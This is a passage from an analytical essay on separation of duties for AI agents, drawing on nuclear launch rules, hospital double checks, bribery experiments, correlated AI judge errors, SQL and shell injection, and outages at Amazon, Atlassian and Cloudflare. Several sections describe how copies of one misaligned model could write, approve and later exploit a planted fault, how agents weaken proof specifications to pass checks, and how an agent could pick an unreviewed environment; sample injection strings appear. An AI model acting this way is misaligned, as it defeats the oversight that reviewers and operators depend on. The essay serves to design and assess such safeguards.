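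Even a strong theorem may leave out the inputs that matter most. The blog kirancodes quotes one of the main theorems about lean-zip, a compression library that comes with proofs. It states that compressing any data of less than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original. The theorem covers only files that lean-zip compressed itself, so it doesn't establish what happens when an attacker sends a file that no compressor produced. A reviewer who read only the words "verified as correct" could easily miss this limit.

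### When one model writes, reviews and starts

All of this assumes that the reviewer is independent of whoever starts the procedure. That assumption is less safe when the same AI model can write, review and run code. AI already writes most of the code at two leading AI companies. An overseer needs to know who reviewed that code, but the published figures mostly cover who wrote it.

The documents for Anthropic's stock-market listing give the share of contributions to the company's codebase that Claude wrote. *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a summary on the Chinese financial site 金融界, puts it at over 90% in September 2026. The headline of LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) instead gives the figure as 90% of Claude's own code, which is not quite the same. The Argentine news site Infobae reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's engineers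 increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line, but this leaves open how many of the changes they read and how closely.

According to the filing, each engineer also contributed on average more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An engineer who spent half an hour a day reading colleagues' new code in 2024 would need 22.5 hours a day to read 45 times as much at the same speed. Some of the new code may need little attention, but it is hard to see how people could still read all of it as they did in 2024. Much of the checking has probably moved to automated tests, other programs or Claude itself.

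Google has published two figures with different definitions. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that engineers had to approve this code, but that doesn't show what they examined before approving it.

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name, concludes that AI is automating some parts of AI research and development but that humans remain involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. A person can steer a change with a one-line request and never read the result, and an engineer may have carefully approved some of the other 12% without steering or contributing. The share of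 changes that a person reviewed could therefore be higher or lower than 88%.

These numbers don't show whether a model approves its own work, and the Clark-Wilson rules don't prevent it. The rules bar anyone who creates or certifies a procedure from running it, but none of the nine requires the certifier to be someone other than the writer. They also identify users by their accounts. A company could give one copy of a model an account for writing and certifying procedures, and another copy an account for starting them. This would satisfy the rules, even though the same model would be making every decision.

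Having one copy of a model write a procedure and another copy review it weakens the review, even if the faults are accidental. Suppose the model leaves a serious fault in one procedure out of 100. A reviewer who misses one fault in ten, regardless of type, would let through one faulty procedure in 1,000. But a second copy of the model may overlook the same faults that the first copy made, which would keep the rate close to one in 100. Prompt injection can have a similar effect if both copies read the same planted text.

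If copies of one misaligned model filled all three roles, the division between starting and deciding would have no real effect. The model could leave the self-transfer fault in the bank's procedure as the writer, approve the procedure as the reviewer, and use the fault months later as the teller. The copies wouldn't need to exchange messages if each could recognise the fault and had the same goals. The model as a whole would have authoring authority, even though the teller would appear to have only parameter authority.

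Proof can remove much of the need to trust the reviewer. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) says he would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it. He argues that it doesn't matter if the model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof. The same model could then write both the procedure and the proof without weakening the result, as long as it couldn't change the checker.

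But the checker can't determine whether the specification matches what the bank wants. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove. In their example, from a test of AI systems that translate mathematics into formal language, one system received the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct answer is 45). The system made *x* a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

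The same thing could happen at the bank if the model defined "valid" so strictly that no set of balances qualified. The statement "every valid state leads to a valid state" would then be true of any procedure, including one that emptied every account, and the checker would accept the proof.

Such failures are common enough to matter. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which 89.5% of the formal statements that an agent wrote for graduate-level mathematics passed the software's checks, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another study, models used as judges missed a quarter of the faults in program specifications written by language models. This is fairly direct evidence against relying on models alone to decide whether a specification is right.

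Someone other than the model therefore has to control the specification. In the project with Theorem, the properties came from existing fuzz tests, so Claude did not choose what to prove. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) describes an explicit division of work in verifying parts of another compression library. Over 1,595 sessions, AI agents built the proofs, people controlled the specifications and the mathematical models of the code, and the proof checker Rocq examined the results.

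This leaves people with much less to read, since a specification for the bank's transfer fits on one page, while its proof could be far longer. But the page has to include every assumption. The guarantees that Shlyakhtun and colleagues proved hold only if the calling code meets certain preconditions. If the bank's proof assumed that the source and destination accounts differed, the transfer would be safe only if other software checked this every time, because an untrusted agent has no reason to respect the assumption.

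## Two-person rules

Under Clark and Wilson's rules, an employee who certifies a fraudulent procedure needs someone else to run it. Many organisations apply the same idea when an action is taken, through a two-person rule that requires two authorised people to take part before the action can happen. The term covers two arrangements. In a joint start, both people must perform the same act to start the action. In split control, one person chooses what the action does and another starts it.

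Suppose the company in the rollback example no longer wants one engineer to press the button alone. Under a joint start, two engineers have to press it within a few seconds of each other. Each can prevent a rollback but can't start one alone or affect which version comes back. Hawaii adopted a joint start for public alerts after a false missile warning in 2018. Under split control, one engineer chooses the version and another decides whether to restore it.

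Under a joint start, a dishonest engineer has to persuade or deceive a colleague into pressing the button. Under split control, a dishonest engineer who has chosen a harmful version needs only a colleague who presses the button without checking it. If the dishonest engineer is the one who presses, the most they can do is start the chosen rollback at a bad moment or refuse to start it.

### Launching a nuclear missile

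The United States uses both arrangements to control its nuclear missiles. The president chooses the attack, usually from options that planners have prepared and military lawyers have examined. Blair (2018) writes in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that a prepared option would take only minutes to carry out, while a new one could take hours or days. The president therefore normally uses menu authority, but can order a new plan if there is time.

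Once the president has confirmed their identity with a code card, a command centre in the Pentagon sends the order directly to the launch crews. The order contains the war plan, the starting time, a code that unlocks the weapons and another code that must match one in the crew's safe. Blair, Philippe and Weiner (2020) explain in *Right of Launch* that a limited strike uses a selective unlock code, which lets crews fire only the missiles that the chosen option covers. The crews have the keys to fire other missiles, but not the codes to unlock them. Crews of land-based missiles also type in the target coordinates, even though they don't choose the targets.

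The crews then start the launch jointly. At Delta One, a former control centre for Minuteman missiles, two officers each put a key into their own console and had to turn the keys in unison, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*. The switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both at once. The two turns counted together as one vote, and the missiles launched only after a second vote from another control centre or an aircraft. Wiese's *The myth of the big red button* describes a similar procedure for today's Minuteman III missiles. A code first enables the missile, which one officer compares to cocking a pistol, and the key turns then launch it.

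The official two-person rule covers more than turning keys. According to the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, at least two cleared people who know the task must be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon. Each must be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised action, so the second person can check what the first does.

Key turning makes an unauthorised launch less likely because more people have to take part. A selective unlock code limits the damage such a launch can do. If an attack option covers two of the 50 missiles in a squadron, rogue crews with the selective code could fire those two at the wrong time, but no others. Blair and colleagues point out, however, that a president who fears losing communications might also release a universal unlock code, which lets crews launch all their weapons. Rogue crews could then fire all 50 missiles without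 needing any more people.

Restoring the limit is slow because the National Security Agency has to issue new codes and staff have to carry them to every missile base and submarine. This often takes a full day at a missile base, and some submarines need days or weeks to return to port. A company that temporarily widens an AI agent's permissions has the same problem if they can be misused before the company can withdraw them.

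Neither arrangement checks the president's own choice. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) says that the president has sole authority to authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and that military advisers must transmit and implement the order. An earlier edition, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes, adds that the president doesn't need the agreement of those advisers or of Congress. Blair describes the two-person rule as barring control by any single person "other than the president". The crews check only that the codes match, and because the president doesn't hold the codes, a match shows only that the order came from a command centre that does.

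In 2017, a former and a serving head of US Strategic Command said that commanders could refuse an illegal order. Blair finds this unconvincing because the Pentagon would normally send the order to the crews and the commanders at the same time, and a cancellation would almost certainly arrive too late. Blair thinks more highly of a proposal by Betts and Waxman, under which any order to use nuclear weapons first would require the defense secretary to confirm that it came from the president and the attorney general to certify that it was legal. The attorney general's certification would add a check on the content of the order, although Blair warns that it could become a rubber stamp without firm guidelines agreed in advance.

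### How much a second person helps

Suppose two engineers must both press a button to start a rollback, and each would press it in 1% of the cases where no rollback is due. If their errors are independent, both will press it in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of those cases, or 0.01%, which makes wrongful rollbacks 100 times rarer than if one engineer could trigger them alone.

Now suppose that both engineers read the same error counter, and that a fault in it misleads both of them in 0.5% of cases. In the other 99.5%, they still err independently. The chance that both err is

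0.005 + 0.995 × 0.01² ≈ 0.0051

This is about 0.51%, 51 times the previous figure. One engineer alone would now err in about 1.5% of cases, so adding the second cuts wrongful rollbacks only to about a third.

Halving each engineer's independent error rate would lower the joint rate only from 0.51% to 0.50%, and adding a third engineer who reads the same counter would have the same effect. Giving the second engineer a different source of information would help the company far more.

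Requiring two people also makes a justified action more likely to be blocked. If each engineer independently refuses 1% of the rollbacks that should go ahead, the pair will block nearly 2% of them. Nuclear planners want missiles to launch whenever the president orders it and never otherwise, so they require votes from some of the crews but not all. Blair and colleagues report that ten people control a squadron, which makes five two-person crews, and that two votes are enough for a launch. Wiese adds that several crews can override one that tries to block an authorised launch.

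Suppose that each of the five crews independently has a 1% chance of wrongly voting to launch and a 1% chance of failing to vote for an authorised launch. At least two crews would wrongly vote to launch in about 0.1% of cases, ten times the rate for a fixed pair of crews. But an authorised launch would fail only if at least four crews failed to vote, which would happen about once in 20 million cases. These rates are invented, and the crews' errors might not be independent, because a convincing forged order could mislead all five at once.

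### Nurses who check each other's doses

Hospitals have used two-person checks for decades, so researchers can measure how independent the checks are in practice. One nurse determines the contents of a dose by preparing it, and a second nurse checks it before the patient receives it.

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2020) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in a children's hospital. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

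The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Only 36 of these (1.0%) received an independent check. In 3,296 cases (92.5%) the check was primed, meaning that the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. The remaining 6.5% had an incomplete check or none.

The required checks brought no clear benefit. The odds of an error with a double check were 0.89 times the odds without one, with an uncertainty range of 0.65 to 1.21, so the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of about a third to a modest increase. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show much about whether independent checking works.

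Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the hospital didn't require it. Among those 1,577 doses, the odds of an error were 29% lower with a check than without, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps nurses pay more attention to a check they have chosen to make. But the nurses who asked for a second opinion may have been more careful to begin with, and an observational study can't easily separate the two explanations.

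The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* (2019) replied to a review of 13 studies that had found too little evidence that double checks reduce errors. The institute objects that six of the studies measured only whether nurses followed the rule, and that most didn't distinguish independent checks from primed ones. It cites two good-quality studies of independent checks, and says both found fewer errors with double checks. One was a randomised simulation in which double checks caught more wrong vials and, by a smaller margin, more errors in doses based on a patient's weight.

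Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) summarise the same review less favourably in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*. They report that only one of its good-quality studies found a significant benefit, while another found no association. They also say a second person can weaken a check, because each nurse may rely on the other and a junior nurse may hesitate to question a senior one. The institute acknowledges a related problem in the simulation, where a more experienced second nurse sometimes talked the first out of acting on a suspected error.

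The institute recommends independent checks only for selected high-risk drugs and tasks, a narrower policy than many hospitals have, and says that hospitals should first consider stronger measures such as barcode scanning. This seems sensible given the arithmetic above, since a primed check gives both nurses a shared cause of error. It is uncertain how often busy nurses can make a truly independent check, even for a short list of drugs.

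### Two officials and one bribe

Nurses are trying to avoid errors, but many two-person rules exist to stop deliberate wrongdoing. Anti-corruption bodies often recommend the four-eyes principle, which requires two officials to make a decision together. If one official in four would take a bribe and officials decided independently, both members of a pair would take one only about 6% of the time.

Schikora (2011) tested this with 192 participants in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*. In each of ten rounds, a participant playing a briber could offer an official up to 12 units of money, and the official received triple the offer if they accepted it. The official could then do the briber a favour that cost the official 4 units, earned the briber 16, and cost the public 24. The public's losses fell on other participants or on a donation to Doctors without Borders.

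In some groups one official decided alone, and in others two decided together and either could block the deal. If the two disagreed twice, they could exchange messages for one minute, and if they still disagreed, the honest option applied.

Corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time with one official, 47% with two officials who each received the full bribe, and 42% with two who had to share it. The veto was a weak safeguard even when the two officials disagreed at first about whether to do the favour. In those cases, 72.6% of deals still ended in corruption when each official received the full bribe, and 52.7% did when they shared it.

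The messages help explain why, as the second official often acted as a partner in the scheme. In more than half of the 132 statements that Schikora classified, officials argued for cooperating with the briber or holding out for larger bribes. They mentioned the harm to others in only about 12%. Pairs were also more likely than single officials to reward large bribes and reject small ones, which taught the briber to pay more.

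The experiment has limits. Participants earned about €14 on average and faced no risk of prison, and only 28 pairs of officials took part. The same people stayed together for all ten rounds, which gave them time to build a corrupt relationship.

*Do two bribe less than one* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) put the second person on the briber's side and found a different result. The second person made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when play was repeated. The two studies therefore don't show that pairs are generally more or less corrupt than individuals. Schikora's results show, however, that the right to block a deal isn't enough when the other party can argue for it and both would profit. Changing partners often and preventing private discussion would remove two of the conditions that helped the pairs in that experiment.

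### Two AI agents with the same blind spots

A company might replace both engineers with AI agents and require both to press the rollback button. How much this helps depends largely on how closely their errors match. If each agent errs with probability *e*, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors (0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide), then

probability that both err = *e*² + *ρe*(1 − *e*)

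Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured error correlations in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* by asking language models to judge which of two responses was better. Two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. If a correlation of 0.37 applied to two rollback agents that each err 1% of the time, both would err in about 0.38% of cases, instead of the 0.01% expected if their errors were independent. The errors of identical copies reading the same logs would probably be even more correlated.

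Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same errors. Hossain and colleagues tested three leading judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, each of which was right 91–93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern across more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, so better agents may err less often but be worse at checking each other.

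Kohli (2026) expresses the loss as a number of independent votes in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. For *k* judges with an average error correlation of *ρ*, the number is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 effective votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Human annotators were more independent, with 5.8 effective votes by the same measure. The formula gives about 1.3 effective votes for two of the leading judges that Hossain and colleagues tested.

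A company could instead pair a leading model with a weaker one that makes different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. But the leading models were right about 89% of the time and the small ones only about 66%. At those rates, both models in a mixed pair would be wrong in about 4.8% of cases, compared with 5.3% for two leading models from different companies. The mixed pair would be only slightly safer, and the weaker model would also reject many correct decisions.

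*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking* (2026) likewise found that a checker from another model family shared no fewer errors with the model it checked. The gains came from pairing a model that was reluctant to give a verdict with a more decisive one. Even so, the best combination gave 186 correct verdicts, the same number as a smaller model working alone.

Giving the two agents different information may therefore help more than using different brands of model. One rollback agent could read the error logs while the other saw only failure rates and the time of the last release, without learning what the first had concluded. An attacker who planted instructions in the logs would reach only one of them. This arrangement would also avoid the priming that Westbrook and colleagues observed, but it wouldn't remove the weaknesses that both agents acquired in training.

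These measurements also provide little evidence about misaligned agents. Two agents with the same harmful goal would both press the button, even if they made very different honest mistakes. The same problem arises when copies of one model write, review and start a procedure. Choosing the operators at random wouldn't help if every candidate were a copy of the same model.

### When each agent leaves safety to the others

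Agents with acceptable goals can also fail as a group. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which every agent ran on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost per patient below $1,000. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

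A team had a manager and eight programmers, each responsible for one part of the program. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

More capable models didn't always do worse in teams. In a second task, agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest drop, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A company can't assume that results from one task, or from tests of a single agent, show how safely a team will behave on another task.

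Srinivasan and colleagues then tried what amounts to a two-agent rule, in which a programmer couldn't finish a piece of work until a reviewer approved it. They tested separate reviewers, programmers who reviewed each other, and review by the manager. None of these reliably made teams as safe as a single agent, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but was also unreliable overall.

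The likely reason is diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Another model read the agents' transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. Statistically, the three behaviours accounted for 84% of the safety gap on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the news task, where the effect wasn't significant. These results don't prove that the behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers observed them instead of assigning them.

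In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out what safety required of the whole system, and one programmer became the safety lead, with authority to fix a problem in any part of it. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of a single agent. On the news task, teams came within a few points of that level for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind. The experiments covered only Claude models, so other models may respond differently.

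When two agents must start an action together, this suggests making one of them explicitly responsible for checking the whole action, so that neither treats the other's approval as proof that someone has checked. But the safety lead in the experiment could also rewrite any file, which gave it control over what the entire program did. That worked with agents that shared their overseers' aims, but a misaligned lead could use the same power to do harm. A safer version might let the lead test the finished program and block its release, but not edit it. The reviewers in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment could withhold approval only from individual pieces of work, so the experiment doesn't show whether a veto over the finished program would be enough.

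## Parameters in deployment pipelines

Whoever starts a run of a release pipeline sets its parameters, which for a rollback include the version to restore and the servers to restore it on. Anyone who approves the pipeline's steps is therefore approving many possible runs, most of which nobody has tried.

GitHub, where many companies store and build their code, is a typical example. Its documentation describes a workflow as an automated process that a team defines in a file stored with its code. A person or another program can start some workflows on request and supply values called inputs. The workflow's author gives each input one of five types: a yes-or-no value, a choice from a list, a number, an environment (such as the test or live servers), or free text. GitHub then inserts the values wherever the workflow's steps refer to them.

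Suppose a rollback workflow asks for one of 3 environments, one of 10 versions, a percentage of servers from 1 to 100, and whether to clear stored pages. Whoever starts the workflow can choose among 3 × 10 × 100 × 2 = 6,000 combinations, which is about 12.6 bits of choice. A reviewer testing one combination a minute would need 100 hours to get through them all.

GitHub's *Actions workflow dispatch workflows now support 25 inputs* (2025) announced an increase in the limit from 10 inputs to 25. Ten yes-or-no inputs give 1,024 combinations, while 25 give more than 33 million. Even so, the higher limit may make some workflows easier to check, because teams that needed more than ten values had been packing several into one piece of text, and separate inputs can each have a type.

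### Four kinds of parameter

What later steps do with a parameter's value matters more than how many values it can take. Sorting parameters into four kinds helps a reviewer.

| Parameter | Example | What a reviewer can require |
|---|---|---|
| Choice from a short list | Test servers or live servers | A trial of every value |
| Number in a range | Percentage of servers to update | A smallest and a largest value |
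| Reference to an object | A version, a server or a customer's site | A check of what the object is before the procedure acts on it |
| Text that becomes a command | A label pasted into a script | A way of passing the text that keeps it from becoming a command |

A choice from a short list is menu authority inside a procedure, and the reviewer can approve or remove each option.

A numeric parameter usually has too many possible values to test them all, but the values have an order, so the reviewer can often reason from the extremes. If a procedure is safe when it updates 5% of the servers and when it updates 20%, it is probably safe at 12%. GitHub's documentation of workflow inputs lists no setting for a minimum or maximum, so whoever writes the workflow has to add a range check to its steps.

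References are harder because they have no such order. One server's identifier may differ by a single character from that of a far more important server. The object can also change after review, so the procedure has to look it up at run time.

Text that becomes a command gives the starter the most power, because it removes the difference between filling in a procedure and writing one.

### Text that becomes a command

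Databases provide the simplest example. Programs give most databases their instructions in a language called SQL. Suppose a bank's website asks for a customer's name and builds an instruction by joining the name to some fixed text:

`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom'`

The database returns Tom's balance. But if someone types `tom' or '1'='1` as the name, the quotation mark after "tom" ends the name early, and the rest becomes part of the instruction. The database then looks for every row in which the name is Tom or 1 equals 1. Since 1 always equals 1, it returns everybody's balance.

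In this attack, called SQL injection, the attacker enters code in a blank that the developers left for a name. The US government alert *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (CISA and FBI, 2024) warns that attackers can use such flaws to run arbitrary queries and to steal, change or delete data. The developers meant to grant parameter authority, but they granted authoring authority over everything the website's database account can do.

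The remedy is a prepared statement. The program first sends the database the instruction with a question mark in place of the name. This fixes what the instruction does. The program then sends the name separately, and the database uses it only as a value to compare. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a nonprofit that publishes security advice, explains that the database would then search for a customer whose name is literally `tom' or '1'='1`.

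Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous characters from the input instead. CISA and the FBI call this approach brittle and warn that attackers can often get around it. They note that the database system MySQL has offered prepared statements since 2004. But prepared statements protect only the queries in which developers use them, and SQL injection still came second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from third a year earlier.

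GitHub's *Thinking beyond SQL injection* (2022) points out that some parts of a query cannot be parameters in a prepared statement. OWASP gives table and column names as examples, and recommends matching the user's value against a short list of permitted names in the program, so that the user can only choose from that list. For a sort order, a yes-or-no value is enough.

A prepared statement also doesn't check whether the person asking is allowed to see the answer. If Tom types "cara", the database will return Cara's balance unless the program checks who Tom is. OWASP warns about this attack, in which an attacker replaces one valid value with another that the application is allowed to use but the attacker is not.

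Pipelines have the same weakness when they paste text into a shell script. GitHub's *Script injections* describes a workflow that checks how the title of a proposed code change begins. GitHub inserts the title into the script before the shell reads it. If an attacker chooses the title `a"; ls $GITHUB_WORKSPACE"`, the first quotation mark ends the title early and the shell runs `ls`, which only lists the project's files, but the attacker could have used a more harmful command. According to GitHub's documentation for its code-scanning tool CodeQL, injected code may be able to steal the workflow's passwords and keys, including a temporary credential that sometimes allows changes to the project's code.

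GitHub recommends storing the title in an environment variable, a named value that the script can look up. The script's text then contains only the variable's name, so the shell works out which commands to run before it reads the title. A prepared statement protects a database query in roughly the same way. A step that passes text to a language model has no equivalent protection because, as NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* explains, such models don't separate data from instructions.

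A reviewer can't tell from a parameter's official type whether its value will be run as a command. GitHub gives `zzz";echo${IFS}"hello";#` as an example of a valid branch name, and it contains a shell command. A reviewer could reasonably classify a branch name as a reference and miss that a later step pastes it into a script. To find such faults, the reviewer has to follow each value through every step that uses it.

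GitHub's main example of workflow inputs pastes a free-text value called "tags" directly into a shell command, so anyone allowed to start that workflow could add commands of their own. This may matter little if only trusted engineers can start it. But if a company gives an AI agent permission to start the workflow, the agent can also write commands that act on everything the workflow's credentials can reach.

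### A mistyped input at Amazon

A parameter's value can do great damage without being run as a command. Amazon's S3 service stores files for many other companies' websites and applications. *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, published by Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes the disruption at its Northern Virginia site on 28 February 2017.

The S3 team was investigating why the billing system was running slowly. At 9:37 a.m., an authorised employee following an established playbook ran a command to remove a few servers from one of the subsystems that billing used. The employee entered one of the command's inputs incorrectly, and the command removed more servers than intended.

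The extra servers supported two other subsystems. One was the index, which records where every stored file in the region is. S3 needs it to retrieve, list, store or delete anything. The other was the placement subsystem, which finds space for new files and depends on the index. Both had lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart, and S3 could not serve requests while they restarted. Other Amazon services that depended on S3 also failed, including the one that starts new virtual servers. For two hours Amazon could not update its status page, because the tool for editing it used S3.

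| Time (Pacific) | Event | Time since the command |
|---|---|---|
| 9:37 am | The employee runs the command | |
| 12:26 pm | The index starts serving requests to retrieve, list and delete files | 2 h 49 min |
| 1:18 pm | The index recovers fully | 3 h 41 min |
| 1:54 pm | The placement subsystem recovers, and S3 works normally | 4 h 17 min |

Amazon had designed S3 to survive the loss of many servers, and its staff routinely removed and replaced them. But Amazon had not completely restarted either subsystem in the larger regions for many years, and S3 had grown enormously. The restart and the safety checks on S3's records took longer than Amazon expected.

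AWS does not specify in its account whether the mistyped input was a number or a reference to particular servers. The limits it then added work in either case. The tool now removes capacity more slowly and blocks any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum required capacity. AWS also began checking its other tools for similar protections, and brought forward a plan to divide the index into smaller parts so that one failure would affect less of it.

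A minimum capacity is a better limit than a cap on each command because it takes account of the subsystem's current state as well as the command's input. Suppose a subsystem has 100 servers and needs 60. A cap of 10 servers removed per command would stop one large mistake, but five commands in a row would still leave only 50 servers. A tool that enforces the minimum would refuse the fifth command. It would also refuse the first if faults had already reduced the subsystem to 65 servers.

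### 883 deleted sites at Atlassian

Atlassian, which sells project management software, had more review in place than Amazon's account describes, and its mistake took much longer to repair. Atlassian (2022) published a detailed report on the incident that month.

The company had built the functions of a separate app called Insight into one of its main products, so it wanted to delete the old app from customers' sites. A site is the container for everything a customer uses, including several products and their data. One team asked for the deletion and another ran it with an existing script. The first team was supposed to supply the identifiers of the apps, but it supplied those of the whole sites.

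The deletion interface accepted identifiers for both apps and sites, and deleted whichever the identifier referred to. It did not warn the engineers whether they were about to delete an app or a site.

Three checks failed to reveal the mistake. Colleagues who reviewed the script concentrated on which interface it called and how, and did not check what the identifiers referred to. Engineers tested the script on a copy of the system, but the identifiers did not exist there, so the test could not show that they were wrong. The engineers then ran it on 30 real sites, where it correctly deleted only the app because those identifiers came from a list made before the misunderstanding between the teams.

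The successful trial therefore tested the script and those 30 values, but not the next list. On 5 April 2022, the script ran on that list from 07:38 to 08:01 UTC and deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers.

A customer reported a problem eight minutes into the script's run, when it had probably deleted about 300 sites. Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm, because the script deleted the sites through a standard process. Engineers confirmed the link between the complaint and the script at 08:53, almost an hour after the script had finished.

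Atlassian had backups and knew how to restore one site, but had no automated way to restore hundreds at once. Its first method involved about 70 steps and would have taken three weeks to restore all the customers. A second method kept the sites' old identifiers, which removed more than half of the steps. The first customers regained access on 8 April and the last on 18 April. Many customers could not report the problem through the usual support form, which required the address of a working site.

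A single line in the script could have prevented this by looking up each identifier and stopping if it did not belong to an Insight app. The interface could also have required its caller to state whether to delete an app or a site. Either check would have restricted the identifiers, which could refer to almost anything, to one kind of object.

### Missing and oversized values

People who write procedures tend to think about the values that users will enter, and may forget what happens when a value is left blank. In early 2023, Google staff used an internal tool to set up cloud servers for UniSuper, an Australian pension fund. They followed the company's procedures but left one parameter blank. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) explains that the tool then applied a default the staff did not know about, a fixed term of one year. When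 the year ended, the system deleted the servers. UniSuper got no warning because the system sent warnings only for deletions that a customer had requested. Recovery took several days and relied partly on backups that the deletion had not affected.

Software can also omit a value when it calls other software. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, lets customers use their own blocks of internet addresses on its network. In *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, Tuber and Trumic (2026) describe how the company tried to automate the removal of blocks that customers no longer wanted. A cleanup program was meant to request only the blocks awaiting deletion, but it sent the filter's name without a value. The server treated the missing value as no filter and returned every customer's blocks, which the program then began to delete.

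The program withdrew about 1,100 of the address blocks that customers had brought to Cloudflare, a quarter of the total, in the 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it. Services at those addresses became unreachable, and engineers restored the last of them about five hours after the withdrawals began. Cloudflare had made the change as part of a campaign to replace risky manual work with safer automation. It had reviewed and tested the code, but the tests followed the steps a customer would take and did not cover a program acting on its own.

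Tuber and Trumic promise a stricter definition of a valid request, and a circuit breaker that stops changes when they happen too fast or affect too much. The stricter definition would deal with this fault, but the circuit breaker is more valuable because it would also limit the damage from faults nobody has thought of.

Data files can act as parameters too, even though nobody types them in. An earlier Cloudflare failure, on 18 November 2025, began with a file that the company's systems generated every fiveminutes. The file listed the traits a program used to recognise automated visitors. According to Cloudflare (2025), a change to database permissions made a query return duplicate entries, and the file more than doubled in length. The software that handled web traffic had room for 200 traits and normally used about 60. When it received more than 200, it crashed, and much of Cloudflare's network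 stopped serving pages for about three hours.

The software had a limit on its input, but it crashed when a file exceeded that limit. An older version instead gave every visitor a score of zero, which led some customers' sites to block real people. Rejecting the new file and continuing with the previous one would have been better than either response. Cloudflare now plans to check the files it generates as strictly as files from users.

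Companies often release new code gradually but new data all at once. Willison (2025) quotes Google's report on a failure that June. New code had gone through a region-by-region release without failing because nothing had yet made the faulty part run. Then someone added policy data with blank fields, which spread around the world within seconds and crashed the code everywhere.

### Where to put the limit

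To prevent harmful values, a company can rely on the person who enters them, a reviewer, or checks inside the procedure. Amazon's employee had permission and followed the playbook, so choosing staff more carefully would probably not have helped much. If someone enters a wrong value once in 1,000 runs, a team that runs the command 5,000 times a year should expect five mistakes a year. Training might reduce that number, but it wouldn't stop someone who runs the command and chooses the worst value on purpose.

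Review before use covers only the steps, as Atlassian discovered, but review of each run can also cover the values. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, a company can name up to six people or teams as required reviewers for an environment. A run that uses the environment then waits, without access to its passwords and keys, until one of them approves it. The company has to turn on a separate option to stop people from approving runs they started, and administrators can bypass the rules unless the company forbids it.

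Protection rules apply to an environment, and the environment can be one of the workflow's inputs. If the live servers require approval and the test servers don't, an agent that sets this input also decides whether anyone reviews the run. This is safe if the credentials for the live servers are available only through the protected environment. If the workflow can get them elsewhere, the agent could name the test environment and still change the live servers without review.

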